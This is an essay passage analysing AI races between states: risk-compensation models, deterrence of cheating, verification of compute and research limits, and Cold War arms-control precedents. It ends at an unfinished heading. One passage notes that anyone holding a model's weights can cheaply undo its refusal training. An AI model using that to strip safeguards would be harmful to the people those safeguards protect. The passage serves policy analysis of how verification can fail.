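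Gan estimates the effect in the illustrative race between three AI companies. If safety research produced 25% more knowledge and the companies didn't race faster in response, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies raise the share of their computing power devoted to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk, so better safety methods still help in this example.

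The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment compensated even less. They chose Unsafe only slightly more often when the maximum risk was 10% than when it was 90%, so a typical player's risk of a setback was about 6% instead of about 50%. But unlike states, which can usually find a way to go faster, these players had only two speeds and were already using the faster one more than half the time, so they had little room to speed up.

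### Leaders and laggards

How a state responds to a safer technology also depends on whether it is ahead or behind. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states competing for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait or deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build. At level 2 it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better, which is less likely to win but also less likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 it can deploy without risk. Winning is worth 0, a disaster is worth −1 to both states, and losing is worth −e, where e is the enmity between them, from 0 to 1.

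In one of their examples, e is 0.3, one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1, and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster. What the states do depends on the risk of the most powerful version:

- **Above about 20%.** Both wait. If the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker version.
- **Between about 17% and 20%.** The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the most powerful version.
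- **Below about 17%.** Both deploy their most powerful version straight away.

In the model, reducing the risk of the most powerful version from 22% to 16% raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4% to about 17%. These figures assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available, so safety improvements can backfire even in the best case.

Safety improvements are more likely to help when the states are bitter enemies. Such states are already willing to deploy their most powerful versions of the technology, so making those versions safer changes their behaviour less. Sharing needs the most care between moderate rivals who are holding back because the technology frightens them. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major militaries have avoided fielding for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial improvement might convince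 them that the weapons are safe enough.

Enmity also determines whether a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one. If the states don't much mind losing, both wait for the safe version and there is no risk. The laggard also waits if enmity is moderate or its technology is too poor to win with, and the danger then rises if it catches up. But if enmity is high and the laggard has a decent chance of winning, it gambles on a technology it barely understands. The leader may then rush to finish before its rival causes a disaster. In this high-enmity case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

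In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a leader that learns a rival is close behind drops its precautions. Teams in that model can't wait for a safer version, whereas in the model discussed here, the option to wait makes an even race less risky.

Sharing knowledge with a laggard can make the race safer or more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues warn against trying to manage the gap between great powers and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents a related model of a pact in which the leader shares other technical discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The pact can be self-enforcing, but when the prize for leading is large, it works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too wide nor too narrow.

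### When safety research improves capabilities

Safety cooperation can also speed up a race by making AI systems more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models both more reliable and more useful. Researchers testing for dangerous abilities look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, and the same methods can improve its ordinary performance. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" is useful in tests, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products.

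Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine four risks of working with a rival. Joint research could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help the rival more than oneself. It could expose other national secrets, such as weaknesses in the power grid or in computer networks. It could also give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They then compare four areas of research:

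| Area | Why cooperation could be safe | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | They check claims about AI without improving it | Inspectors learn about hardware and security; a backdoor lets a rival fake compliance |
| Protocols and best practices | They write down what both sides already know | States bend the rules to favour their own industries |
| Shared infrastructure | Some tools, such as testing software, reveal little | Rivals use shared computers or software to build more capable AI |
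| Evaluations | They measure systems instead of improving them | Tests reveal how to get dangerous abilities out of a model |

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols less challenging than the other areas. A state can check how much computing power a rival used to train a model, for instance, without learning how to train a better one. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limited what surveillance flights could reveal by requiring certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Rivals could guard against backdoors in verification tools by developing them openly and paying outsiders to find flaws. Protocols carry little risk of leaks because they mainly put existing knowledge into an agreed form.

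If a best practice is harmless to share because everyone already knows it, sharing it probably won't make safety much easier to achieve, though it may help states know what to expect of each other. New methods would make the most difference, but they are also the most likely to reveal something valuable.

The comparison covers the risks of cooperation but not the benefits, and none of its four categories is risk compensation. It also does not justify avoiding all contact. China has been the largest foreign collaborator on American AI safety papers since 2017, and states have sometimes decided that making a rival safer justified revealing sensitive information, as when the United States shared the basic design of a nuclear safety device with the Soviet Union.

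### Rules, tools and restraint

A safer method can reduce risk if a standard limits speed, but if the standard limits risk, states can use the method to go faster instead. Suppose a standard limits the risk of disaster to 10%. At a hazard of 0.10 per unit of speed, a state can go at a speed of 1. If a new method halves the hazard, the state can go at 2, and the risk stays at 10%. If the standard instead limits speed to 2, a state already at that limit can't go faster, so the method lowers its risk from 20% to 10%. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests policies of this kind, which make AI safer and also cap its capabilities.

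However, the new method makes the speed limit harder to keep. At the old hazard, a state would choose a speed of 2 anyway, so it gains nothing by breaking the limit. At the new hazard, it gets 7.2 by obeying and 8.25 by raising its speed to 5, so the limit may now need penalties.

Methods that make only the slower choice safer are therefore better to share. If the new method halved the hazard only at speeds up to 2, the state would stay at 2 and the risk would fall to 10%. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes do more good by improving a less powerful version of a technology, so that states choose it over the riskier one. They also suggest holding back small safety improvements to the most powerful version until researchers can make it much safer.

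In Fudenberg and Koh's model, reducing the hazard can also lead firms to race, a drawback that faster safety research doesn't have. When safety research moves at half of full speed, a method that halves the effective hazard from 0.9 to 0.45 leaves racing as the only equilibrium, so two firms that could have advanced together without risk now race. A standard should therefore focus on helping developers stay within what safety research can handle, rather than on making it less dangerous to go beyond it.

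Tests that reveal danger may also encourage restraint, because they make developers more aware of the risk without making fast development any safer. But they do less well in Bucknall and colleagues' comparison, because a rival could learn from them how to bring out dangerous abilities. States could share the results, or the tests for less sensitive abilities, and keep the most revealing techniques to themselves.

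The best reason not to worry much about risk compensation is that it can only happen if developers are holding back for safety. One reader argues in a comment on *Notes on risk compensation* that they aren't holding back much. If they are already going as fast as they can, a safety method can't lead them to go faster, so it just makes them safer. The post's author broadly agrees about the present but thinks this could change as AI becomes more powerful and frightening. If so, sharing safety methods is least likely to backfire while states are racing as fast as they can, and becomes riskier once they start to hold back, as a successful standard would get them to do.

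## What must states be able to check before they rely on a standard?

A state that holds back under a common standard takes a risk if it can't tell whether its rival is holding back too. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing AI firms and finds that, when the risk of disaster is high enough, each firm wants to stop only if its rivals stop. When the firms can't see clearly who has stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope of outlasting the others. States that can see each other's conduct can punish cheating, which can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma.

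### Deterring a cheat

In the two-state game with expensive precautions, a state gets 9 for going Fast against a Safe rival, 8 if both are Safe and 4 if both are Fast. In a repeated version, the states choose again every three months, and each plays a grim trigger strategy, which means it stays Safe until the other goes Fast, then goes Fast forever. A state's discount factor, δ, is how much a point next quarter is worth to it today, on a scale from 0 to 1. Impatience lowers δ, as does any chance that the game will end before next quarter.

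A state that stays Safe gets 8 every quarter, worth 8/(1 − δ) in total. A state that cheats gets 9 once and 4 in every later quarter, worth 9 + 4δ/(1 − δ). Staying Safe is at least as good when

δ ≥ (9 − 8)/(9 − 4) = 0.2.

So future losses outweigh today's gain even for a state that values next quarter's payoffs at only a fifth of this quarter's. The threshold depends on the payoffs. In a worked example from the online guide *Repeated Games*, the corresponding payoffs are 5, 3 and 1, and the threshold is 0.5.

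This assumes that the rival notices the cheating within one quarter and can still punish it. Suppose instead that the rival takes k quarters to respond. In each of those quarters, the cheating state has a probability q of getting so far ahead that punishment can no longer affect it, in which case it gets 9 a quarter permanently. Staying Safe is then the better choice only if [δ(1 − q)]ᵏ is at least 0.2. The table gives the lowest discount factor that meets this condition.

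| Time before the rival responds | No chance of a decisive lead | 10% chance each quarter | 20% chance each quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1 year | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 2 years | 0.82 | 0.91 | out of reach |

A small chance of a decisive lead hardly matters if the rival responds quickly. If it takes two years, even a perfectly patient state may do better by cheating. (The same problem appears in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm that sees its rival's progress late gives it time to build a lead.)

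Repetition also fails if both states know when the game will end, a point Friedman and Oprea credit to John Nash in *A Continuous Dilemma*. Neither player has to fear retaliation in the last round, so both defect. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A race that everyone expects to finish on a particular date would have this problem. Even with no fixed end, patient players can get stuck in permanent mutual defection, which is also an equilibrium of the repeated game.

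### The odds of winning by cheating

If the race has one big prize, a state deciding whether to cheat may care more about its chance of winning than about quarterly payoffs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) uses such a model. A secure processor attached to each AI chip would provide the guarantees. It could prove to outsiders how the chip had been used or block forbidden uses.

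In the model, two powers have an agreement on AI, and each could secretly break it. Once one of them detects a violation, both race. The model has four quantities:

- **U(C)** is the value of continued cooperation, set at 1.
- **U(W)** is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe.
- **P(doom)** is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides.
- **P(W|D)** is the probability that the state that cheats first goes on to win.

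Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. A state therefore keeps the agreement if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. If the rival detects cheating quickly, the cheat has little head start and its chance of winning is close to 50%. Cheating is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675, so the agreement holds. If detection is so slow that the cheat has a 90% chance of winning, cheating is worth 1.215 and the agreement fails. The switch comes at 74%. Other assumptions give very different limits:

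| Value of winning | Highest safe P(W\|D) at a 10% risk of catastrophe | At a 30% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 37% | 48% |

In the bottom row, even instant detection isn't enough, because an equal chance of winning makes a race worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise for the value of winning, and much of the optimism in the model's results depends on that choice. The value would be between 2 and 10 for states that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size, and near 1 for states content with their present position.

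They also write that once P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W), cooperation is stable whatever a cheating state's odds of winning. But their own inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U(W). If U(W), the value of winning, is 3, the risk of catastrophe must exceed 67%, not 33%, to deter a state that is certain to win.

The paper acknowledges another weakness in its example, since most governments would rather lose to a foreign power than see everyone die. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit falls from 74% to about 68%, because a failed gamble is not as bad.

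The same inequality shows why a leader may refuse to join. A state with an 80% chance of winning an open race expects a payoff of 1.08 from it, more than the 1 it would get by cooperating. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer concessions, which in this example would need to be worth at least 0.08 to the leader.

They compare agreements in which the hardware only reports violations with agreements in which it blocks them. If the hardware only reports violations, each side can respond fast, but both still have huge numbers of unrestricted chips, so a breakdown could start a sudden and very dangerous race. Blocking violations makes cheating harder, but a state that gets around the block could get far ahead while its rival's chips remain restricted.

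### Agreements that get harder to police

The time available to detect cheating may shrink while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which a leading country and a follower six months behind stop making AI more capable but continue safety research. In the model, both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months.

If the follower starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. This is longer than its six-month lag because 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader's ideas, and it has less left to copy as it gets closer. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7. The visible gap stays the same, but the extra computing power lets the follower achieve more in each month of secret work.

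In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperation, 1 from an open race and 3.2 from cheating without a response. If a country is caught cheating in time for the other to respond, it ends up in an open race. A 32% chance of being caught in time is therefore enough to deter cheating, since (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1) = 0.32. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, which its rival might find intolerable. As the time left to respond shrinks, even a 32% chance requires more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the 1.5 that each country gains by cooperating instead of racing.

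| Assumptions | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never possible |
| Two months' delay in responding | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | never possible |

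These inputs are illustrative, so the exact number of months means little. But the model suggests that a standard which restricts research while letting data centres grow will get steadily harder to police, and that near-equals need the most monitoring, even though they might seem the natural parties to an agreement.

Extreme danger can undermine deterrence too. When Gan assumes that an open race would carry an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused than restart after catching a rival cheating, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after about six months, and cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4.

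A state also needs to know when restrictions will end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement in which China and the NATO countries cap the computing power used to train AI, and compares conditions for raising the cap. A fixed end date is easy to verify but has little to do with whether AI has become safer. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness for AI is a better guide, but states could disagree about whether there has been enough.

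Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties couldn't agree on conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could leave early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. The notice would give the other states some warning of an open departure, but not of a secret one.

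A known end date brings back part of Nash's problem. Finke warns that developers who expect no renewal could spend the remaining time preparing to race. Finke also assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips, which leaves reputation as the main reason to comply.

### Can a state just promise restraint?

Reputation may be a weak restraint on a state that expects to become dominant. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They warn that a state that gains overwhelming power may no longer care about penalties that deter it today, and that its leaders or their aims may change.

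Costly signals don't show whether a state will exercise restraint. They normally work because only a sincere sender will make the sacrifice. But an aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm until it is dominant, so it will make the same sacrifice. Public promises work a little better because breaking them has consequences later. However, American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it.

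Patell and Guest see more promise in escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States would lose if it broke its word. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a violation. But a dominant state might take them back by force, and a stake large enough to deter it may be politically impossible.

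They are more hopeful when rivals doubt that AI can bring such dominance, since a modest increase in confidence might then be enough to prevent a war. A stronger assurance would be to build AI that can't or won't help attack other countries. Rivals would then have to believe that every system they know about has these limits, and that there are no powerful systems they don't know about. Any state relying on a safety standard has to believe much the same about its rivals.

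### What outsiders can check

**Published documents and audits** are the easiest to check. Anyone can read a developer's safety policy, and an auditor can compare it with the company's records. But a company may not follow its policy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that leading AI companies rushed releases and fell short of commitments to invest in safety.

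**Released models** are also fairly easy to inspect because a rival can run its own tests on them, but the results apply only to the version tested. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can cheaply undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer could therefore release a restricted version and privately use a less restricted one.

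**Data centres and chips** are physical objects, so states can count them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that inspectors could control known facilities, if necessary by switching them off. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because one company, ASML, makes all the machines for printing the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes almost all of those chips. Existing chips that a state has hidden are much harder to find. The table measures facilities by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their computing power.

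| Size of facility | Power use | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Very large cooling equipment for the size of the building |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Little, since hospitals and hotels have similar cooling |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container |

One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips can't be ruled out if a state is trying to hide them. They caution that intelligence agencies may do better than public research.

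These sizes matter because even a small facility could exceed a strict limit on training. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, one of the strictest proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. If each H100 sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a facility with 1,000 of them could reach that limit in about a month. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend tracking chips instead of trying to find rogue data centres. Researchers can already trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million might stay unaccounted for even after further work.

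States that know where the chips are still need to find out what they are being used for, and Baker and colleagues describe six ways to do this. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. States could begin using the human methods fairly soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats will be able to get around the technical ones until much more research is done.

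**Secret internal research** is the hardest to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new techniques behind two leading AI models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these techniques with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, so a secret programme would probably need more than eight chips eventually, and larger experiments leave more traces.

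Scher lists 28 possible measures, including resident auditors, search warrants and sting operations. Whistleblowing could be among the more useful, supported by large rewards and asylum for informants' families. There may be only tens of thousands of people with the relevant skills, so it is feasible to interview the most important ones. Interviews will become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research, because these systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than human experts.

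### Why a certificate reveals so little

Many standards govern an organisation's processes by setting out who is responsible for risks, what assessments it must make and what records it must keep. An auditor can check this from interviews and paperwork without seeing the model's weights or code, so certification is relatively easy. The certificate may be accurate, and the organisation may be more careful as a result. But the auditor examines only the work it presents, so a government could have every commercial laboratory certified and still run a secret programme elsewhere.

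Suppose a state is 60% confident that its rival is Safe but needs to be 75% confident before it will choose Safe itself, as in the two-state game where precautions are a small burden. An honest rival and one with a secret programme would both seek the certificate, as with the promise in Aumann's game. The certificate therefore leaves the state's confidence at 60%.

Suppose inspectors find half of all secret programmes and never raise false alarms. If they find nothing, the state's confidence should rise from 60% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 75%, which is just enough. If its confidence had started at 40%, the inspectors would need to find about 78% of secret programmes. Inspections can therefore be imperfect, but they must be more likely to fail a state that cheats than one that complies.

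Even reliable inspections can check the wrong thing. Baker and colleagues point out that states might verify that a model scored below a limit on a test of dangerous abilities without knowing whether that limit makes the world safer.

### Inspection and secrecy

States have the most reason to refuse the inspections that would reveal the most. An inspector with access to a rival's code and models can steal them, and one who learns where its data centres are can help plan an attack on them. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. Gan's model leaves this risk out of its monitoring costs, so the agreements it describes may be harder to reach than they look.

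One solution is to have machines do the inspecting. Baker and colleagues suggest that equipment examined by both sides could analyse a data centre's activity on site while keeping the models, data and code confidential. Scher suggests that an AI system could search a company's code for banned research and report only violations. Inspectors would still need to be sure that the system was given all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

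Each side would also have to trust the equipment. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two security processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Inspectors could take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching a state that had tampered with 1,000 devices. An international body could set a common design for such devices, which may be a better use of standards than certifying paperwork. But according to Patell and Guest, this hardware might take several years to develop.

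Narrow answers also keep states from learning exactly how capable their rivals are. That knowledge can make a race more dangerous, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend that model so that the team with the best performance is more likely to win but not certain to. In the extended model, two states may still cut safety if they learn they are close in capability, but they compete less and take fewer risks if they learn they are far apart.

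Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive a small lead is. In one of the paper's examples, public knowledge of both states' capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below 6 on the paper's scale, and more dangerous when it is above 6. At 6, a state that drops a tenth of its precautions has about a 65% chance of beating an equally capable and fully careful rival, and one that drops half has about a 95% chance.

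Two Cold War cases illustrate both effects. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four, so better information might have prevented the rush. In contrast, the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed a close rival and started the space race. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate their model, so they aren't much of a test of it.

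For AI, this is a reason to design inspections that show whether a rival is complying without showing how advanced it is. Inspectors can check a limit on training runs this way, but counting a country's chips would also reveal roughly how fast it could race. Until the technical equipment is ready, states would have to rely mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and their own spies, and nobody knows how well these would work against a government determined to hide its research.

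## What does arms control show about enemies sharing safety practices?

Rivals have sometimes helped each other with safety even when they couldn't properly inspect each other. The United States and the Soviet Union hid most of their nuclear technology from each other throughout the Cold War, but an accidental or unauthorised explosion on either side could have started a war that neither wanted. American officials therefore wanted Soviet warheads to be hard to set off by mistake, and they let Soviet officials know how they protected their own. This is the closest precedent for publishing AI safety practices that a rival can copy.

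### Locks on warheads

A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code from higher up the chain of command, so a rogue officer or a thief who gets hold of the weapon can't use it. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. That December John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described them in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them.

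Describing the idea cost the United States very little. A lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful or a missile more accurate, and most of the benefit goes to the government that installs it, which keeps control of its own weapons. In the two-state game, this is a precaution whose cost, c, is negative. If the benefit is large enough, a government should install locks even when its rival has none, so neither side needs to trust or inspect the other. (A lock might also make a government more comfortable about keeping weapons near a front line, which would be risk compensation again.)

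The United States has been less willing to share later locks. Ding (2024) argues in *Keep your enemies safer* that the complexity of a safety technology helps to explain whether one state can pass it to another. General information is enough for a simple method, since an engineer who hears that a coded switch can interrupt the arming circuit can design one. Later locks sit deep inside the warhead and have to work with its other parts, so helping a foreign laboratory to build them takes long, close contact between weapons scientists, which secrecy hinders.

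In the 1990s China asked the United States for help with locks for its nuclear weapons, and the United States refused. After September 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but did not share its lock technology, partly because it worried that doing so could breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan also worried that an American-made lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapon.

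With so few cases, the effect of complexity is hard to separate from those of politics and law. Close contact was also sometimes possible. From 1994, American weapons scientists worked with Russian and Chinese colleagues on storing and monitoring nuclear material. They agreed beforehand on what they could discuss and shared protocols and general techniques instead of designs. The programme with Russia lasted until 2005, while the one with China ended in 1999, the year a congressional committee's Cox Report accused China of stealing American warhead secrets.

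Cooperation with China on guarding nuclear material later resumed, and in 2011 the two governments agreed to set up a training centre in Beijing. Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress, in *The Little Known Success Story of U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation*, describe work continuing while the two countries clashed over trade, the South China Sea and North Korea. Enemies can easily agree on protection against theft because stolen material threatens them both, and guarding it better doesn't help either side win a war.

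AI safety methods probably vary in the same way. A checklist or an accident report form is like an early lock, because a rival can use it without meeting the people who wrote it. A method that depends on how one laboratory trains its best model is more like a later lock, because its inventors would have to explain the training to make it work elsewhere. Publishing best practices will spread the simple methods most easily, but the most advanced systems may need different ones.

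### What four agreements asked for

Most arms control agreements require states to do more than accept free advice. The agreements below differ in what a state could gain by cheating and how soon the other side would notice.

| Agreement | What each side gained | What a cheat could gain | How the other side would find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | A fast way to clear up a misunderstanding | Little by ignoring it, perhaps something by lying over it | Immediately, if nobody answered |
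| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Fewer collisions and less risk of an accidental battle | Some intimidation | Immediately, because the victim was there |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | A rival without germ weapons | A secret arsenal | From spies and defectors |
| Missile treaties, from 1972 | A limit on the threat from the other side | Extra weapons | From satellites and, later, inspectors |

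### The hotline

In 1958 Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, suggested a direct link between the American and Soviet leaders. Both governments liked the idea, but talks stalled until the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the need for it obvious. The two governments set up the link the following June by signing a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963).

The memorandum, which is mostly technical, sets out a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier, and divides the cost. Each country gave the other four sets of printers and transmitters for its own language. Each also made the coding tapes for the messages it sent, so neither had to rely on the other to keep them secret. The circuits had to follow the recommendations of the CCITT and CCIR, the international bodies for telegraph and radio standards. The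 two enemies built their most sensitive channel partly on ordinary civil standards, so they did not have to invent a common system.

The leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Six-Day War of June 1967. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, count 19 messages between Premier Kosygin and President Johnson in six days. The best example of its value came on 8 June, when Johnson used it to tell Kosygin about the attack on an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, in the Mediterranean. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

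However, neither side had used the hotline during the three weeks in which the crisis built up. Simon and Simon suspect that Soviet leaders prepared their first message in advance to buy time for their Arab allies, though the evidence is circumstantial. On 10 June Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel didn't stop fighting. The speed of the exchange was also dangerous. A KGB officer had been told to sound out an American official about how the United States would react to Soviet intervention, but the leaders had already finished their most urgent exchanges by the time the two met for lunch.

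The hotline made it easier to reassure a rival, but also to threaten or mislead one. It is useful when both leaders want to avoid a war and may be misreading each other, but it can't make them want to talk. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* reports that North Korea stopped answering its lines to the South in February 2016 and didn't pick up again until January 2018.

### Rules for ships that meet at sea

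In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often followed and buzzed each other and occasionally collided. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs then settled the text of an agreement in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement requires ships to take steps to avoid collisions, use accepted international signals when manoeuvring near each other, and keep a safe distance while spying. They may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships or shine lights at their bridges. Complaints go through naval attachés, and the two navies meet every year to review them. The agreement doesn't limit the number of ships or weapons on either side.

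Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, explain why the Soviet Union changed its mind. By 1970 its navy was operating worldwide, and a collision could have drawn in nearby ships before either government could stop it. A Soviet interpreter privately told the Americans that naval leaders worried about inexperienced captains. The Soviet Union had also built up its own fleet of spy ships, which were as easy to harass as American ones. Each side now had something to lose from rough behaviour, and relations were improving anyway.

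Encounters between rival navies are a repeated game in which cheating is hard to hide. If a captain steers his ship at a rival's, the rival's crew sees it, and their navy can retaliate within days. In the repeated two-state game, punishment that fast can sustain cooperation even between impatient states. A near miss at sea also gives neither side a decisive lead.

The same kind of rules has worked less well between the United States and China. By 2009 the two countries had a bilateral agreement on avoiding confrontations, a voluntary code for naval encounters and the international collision regulations. Redden and Saunders think these were clear enough to prevent dangerous encounters at sea. Yet Chinese vessels harassed American survey ships in 2001, 2002 and 2009, and in 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, killing the Chinese pilot. (For encounters between military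 aircraft there were only customs, no written rules.)

Redden and Saunders argue that China wanted these encounters to be risky. It regards American surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast as illegal and threatening, and a real chance of a collision might persuade the Americans to stay away. Redden and Saunders write for an American military university and infer Chinese motives partly from behaviour, so China would no doubt describe its motives differently. But the same two navies behaved professionally towards each other when they hunted pirates in the Gulf of Aden, where China had no such objection and so did not have the same incentive to break the rules.

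So even a clear rule on AI may fail if a state benefits from the danger. A state that is behind and wants its rival to slow down might find it useful to look reckless.

### A ban that nobody could check

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and over the next few years it destroyed its stockpile. He made the announcement without a treaty with the Soviet Union, although both countries had advanced germ weapons by then, according to Tucker and Mahan (2009), *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*. One official reason was that the weapons were unpredictable, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* recounts. The United States also had nuclear weapons, so it could give up biological ones and still deter an attack.

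Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons everywhere. According to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, the Soviet Union opposed the draft until 1971 and then negotiated the final text with the United States. That text dropped two of Britain's provisions, on-site inspections and a ban on research. States signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

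At that time the Soviet Union was starting a huge expansion of its own programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. It became the largest biological weapons programme any country has ever had. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the convention gave nobody the right to investigate on site. Detailed evidence of the programme reached the West only in 1989, when the Soviet scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. According to Zilinskas, the public didn't learn his name until 1994.

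The United States and Britain protested privately in May 1990, 18 years after the treaty was signed. In the repeated game with expensive precautions, a response that slow deters only a state that values next year's payoffs at least 91% as much as this year's, even if cheating can never produce a decisive lead. This calculation overstates the treaty's power to deter, because it assumes the other side would retaliate by rearming. The United States had given up germ weapons for its own reasons and never resumed them, so the Soviet Union had no such retaliation to fear.

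Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet weapons scientist who brought the Foreign Ministry his government's written reply, later called the reply a lie from beginning to end. President Gorbachev tried to close the programme, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012) conclude in *The Soviet biological weapons program* that the American and British governments never got clear evidence that he succeeded. Russia denies having any biological weapons. The denial is hard to test because the equipment and skills in Russia's large pharmaceutical industry can also be used to make them.

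The Soviet case is a serious warning for a voluntary AI standard. Both superpowers agreed to the same rule, and the Soviet Union did the opposite for about two decades. Removing the research ban also left a gap in the rule, and AI standards are weakest on research too.

### Missile limits and the problem of leaving

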